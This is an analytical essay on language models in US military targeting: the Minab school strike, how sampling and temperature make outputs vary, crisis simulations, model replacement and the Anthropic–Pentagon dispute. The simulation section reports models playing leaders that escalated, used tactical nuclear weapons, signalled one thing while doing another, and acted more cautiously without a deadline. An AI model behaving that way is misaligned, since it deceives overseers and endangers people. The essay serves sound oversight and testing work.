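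None of these accounts says that Claude chose the school or that an image model mistook it for a barracks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says the school ended up on an "AI-generated target list" but also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Bloomberg's sources say the site was already mislabeled when it entered Maven and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. On that evidence, the main cause was outdated data that people failed to check, and the software passed the error on quickly.

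Analysts could have checked the targets in a reasonable time. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a target with recent images, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or about three working days for 20 analysts. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and planners could have spent some of the time saved on these checks.

Outsiders still cannot confirm most of this account. In mid-October the Pentagon had not published its report, and officials intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that stage. Hindustan Times' *AI use,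 faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in another strike that day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd. The article mentions no role for AI in the Lamerd strike.

### Why language models are harder to predict than classifiers

A model that labels vehicles in images returns one of a few labels, so testers can count its errors for each label. A language model accepts any text and can return any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, there are about 10^940 possible answers of 200 fragments each. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list. Two good summaries of the same report may not share a sentence, so somebody has to judge each answer separately.

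The model writes one fragment at a time. It scores every fragment in its vocabulary, divides each score by a setting called temperature, and turns the results into probabilities with the same formula that target-recognition models use for their labels. The software then uses these probabilities to draw a fragment at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose a summary has reached the words "The site is a", and only two continuations are plausible, "military" with a score of 3 and "former" with a score of 2. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "military" 73 per cent of the time and "former" 27 per cent. At 0.5, the shares are 88 and 12 per cent. The rest of the summary will tend to fit the word chosen, so two officers who ask the same question may read opposite accounts.

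Operators can set the temperature close to zero, which makes the software choose the highest-scoring fragment nearly every time. This removes most of the variation between runs, though tiny rounding differences like those Lockheed's dogfighting team found can still change the choice when the top scores are close. A low temperature doesn't make the software less sensitive to wording. "Confirm that this site is military" and "What is this site used for now?" produce different scores, and an officer in a hurry is more likely to type the first.

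Errors in fluent prose are also hard to spot. For example, a model might summarise a hypothetical record reading "naval facility, last confirmed in 2013" as "naval facility". Every word of the summary comes from the source, but the most important fact is missing. War on the Rocks cites HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those questions test what a model remembers from training, while a model in Maven can consult documents, so its error rate there, which nobody has published, could be much lower.

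### Models playing national leaders

In most experiments on how language models behave in simulated crises, the model makes decisions for a whole country, a much bigger role than any reported for Claude in Maven.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight agents, all using the same model, each ran an imaginary country for 14 turns. The agents chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to a nuclear strike. The team tested five models in three scenarios, one that began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no conflict. All five models escalated at times, in patterns that were hard to predict, and they tended to start arms races. Nuclear strikes were rare. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and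 avoid harm.

A fixed menu makes answers easy to count but hides differences that would appear in free-form answers. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) had five models write free-form answers. They gave each model the same crisis repeatedly and compared its answers using a score designed to reflect meaning more than phrasing. Every model's answers differed in substance from run to run. They then set the temperature to zero and reworded the questions without changing their meaning. For most of the models, rewording could change the answers more than random sampling had.

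Companies have since replaced all of those models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which could differ from the signal. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games but rarely launched full strategic attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

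The most useful result for testers is that GPT-5.2 escalated sharply when a game had a fixed end. It won 75 per cent of those games, but in open-ended games it was restrained and won none. A test without a deadline would therefore have made the model look cautious, although a staff using it in a real crisis would almost certainly have faced a deadline.

These experiments are much weaker evidence of what a real staff would do. A model playing a president has no population to lose, no allies calling and no general who might refuse an order. The researchers write the options and the rules. The 21 games among three models are a small sample of possible crises. The models may also be following the conventions of fiction about nuclear war, where leaders seldom back down.

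In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated US–China crisis to 214 national security experts and to language models. The experts and models broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The discussions it simulated between players were implausibly harmonious, so a simulated staff may lack the disagreement that leads a real staff to reconsider.

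None of these studies tested how a working staff's plans change when it uses a language model. An experiment could give some staffs a model and others none, present them all with the same crisis, and compare the options that reach the commander. Until someone runs such an experiment, the simulations are better evidence that small changes in the setting can change a model's advice than that AI would lead a government into nuclear war.

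### A new model within 30 days

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the Pentagon to adopt frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, within 30 days of their release. According to War on the Rocks, the strategy left it to later guidance to explain how to do this, and President Trump's memorandum in June repeated the deadline.

The military has good reasons to hurry. Companies release new models every few months, while a single security authorisation for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. At that pace, troops would always be using models that civilians had abandoned, with all their known faults.

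But replacing a model, like retraining one, makes earlier test results unreliable. Prompts that staff refined over months, such as an instruction to keep dates in every summary, may work less well or have side effects. The new model may also give different advice. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios and found that some, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended markedly more escalation than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

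When operators are used to one model's mistakes, switching to a more accurate model can even increase the number they miss. Suppose the old model makes a mistake in 40 of every 1,000 summaries, and analysts catch three-quarters of them, so ten get through. The new model makes only 30 mistakes, but 20 are of an unfamiliar kind, and analysts catch only a quarter of those, so 15 of the unfamiliar mistakes alone get through.

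| | Mistakes per 1,000 summaries | Mistakes that analysts miss |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 10 |
| New model, familiar mistakes | 10 | 2.5 |
| New model, unfamiliar mistakes | 20 | 15 |
| New model, total | 30 | 17.5 |

With the better model, the staff miss 75 per cent more errors. The analysts would presumably learn its weaknesses eventually, but a unit that gets a new model every few months may never have enough time to do so.

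Thirty days is long enough to test a model for one job. If an officer needs 20 minutes to judge an answer, 300 trials take 100 hours. But Maven's users use the same model for many jobs, and testing it for 50 of them would take 5,000 hours, or a month's work for about 30 officers. War on the Rocks argues that no office in the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI at the scale required, and that the department relies on benchmarks its suppliers provide. The 30-day deadline would be safer if it applied to making a new model available for trials, and users switched to the model for each job only after it had been tested for that job.

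### The dispute with Anthropic

A political dispute can also force the military to change models. Anthropic's terms, which the Pentagon had accepted in 2025, restricted the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the terms were renegotiated in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted a clause allowing "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to give up the restrictions. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Central Command used Claude against Iran within hours of that order. Anthropic went to court, with mixed results.

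Hegseth holds that a supplier must allow whatever the Pentagon deems lawful, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He said troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", Business Standard reports. There is a substantial argument for his position. Unlike companies, governments answer to voters and courts for how they fight, and no commander wants to find out in the middle of a war that a supplier objects to a mission. Anthropic said the Pentagon's proposed compromise contained wording that would have let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will, according to Lee's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026).

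Neither of Anthropic's restrictions seems to cover software that ranks targets for an officer to approve. Both sides could have fully honoured the original terms without making the school in Minab any safer. The dispute was about which purposes are acceptable, while the inquiry into the strike was about data, haste and checking.

Suppliers know things about their models' reliability that buyers don't, such as which tasks a model failed in the company's own tests. Aircraft manufacturers set limits on speed and load for the same reason, and air forces don't treat those limits as interference. The June memorandum makes such limits harder to agree on. According to a War on the Rocks commentary, the memorandum orders the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that restrict its use of their technology, and so favours suppliers that impose fewer limits when the Pentagon cannot verify what any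 of them deliver. The commentary also identifies several problems with leaving such policy to companies. Congress could decide which purposes are allowed, and contracts could still require suppliers to disclose the conditions in which their models fail.

The phase-out also exposed a practical weakness. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and couldn't easily switch on other models in classified systems. By May the department had authorised eight suppliers for its most highly classified networks. That protects it against losing one, but each extra model needs its own tests and prompts.

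### Checks on language models in targeting

Tests should match the task the model is used for. For summaries, officers could take 300 real intelligence reports and count how often the model drops a date, removes a "possibly" or adds a fact. They should repeat some questions in different words and under an artificial deadline, since both can change the answer. For target lists, testers could add sites that have changed use, such as a barracks that is now a clinic, and count how many the staff and software together remove. A test of the model alone would not reveal the mistaken belief that Maven was already checking for old data.

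Before switching language models, a unit can run the old and new models side by side, as it can with a retrained image model. A list of the errors only the new model makes is more useful than the total number of errors, and trainers can show analysts that list before the switch. The unit should also agree in advance which errors would stop the switch, regardless of average performance, and its contract should keep the old model available long enough for the unit to switch back.

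Every factual claim in a summary should link to its source document and show that document's date. An officer who sees that "naval facility" is based on an image many years old has a specific reason to ask for a newer one. A model can link a claim to a real document that doesn't support it, so testers need to check a sample of the links. Links also can't lead to evidence the system never received. In the Minab case, the analyst's 2019 note was in a separate system, and connecting the two databases would have helped more than any improvement to the language model.

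Language models could be allowed to search and summarise but barred from supplying coordinates, which ordinary software can copy exactly from a verified record. The system could also block a target from being sent for approval until someone has compared it with recent images. Commanders bypassed warnings before the Minab strike, so an override should require a named officer and a written reason. This would take a minute or two in an emergency and leave a record for investigators.

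After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some anomalies. For this monitoring to be useful, analysts would also need to estimate how many errors it misses. They could recheck a random sample of the targets that the software had passed, without seeing its verdict, and repeat this whenever the model changed. If a sample of 300 contained no errors, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 of the passed targets was wrong. In a campaign against 13,000 targets, up to 130 could still be mistaken.
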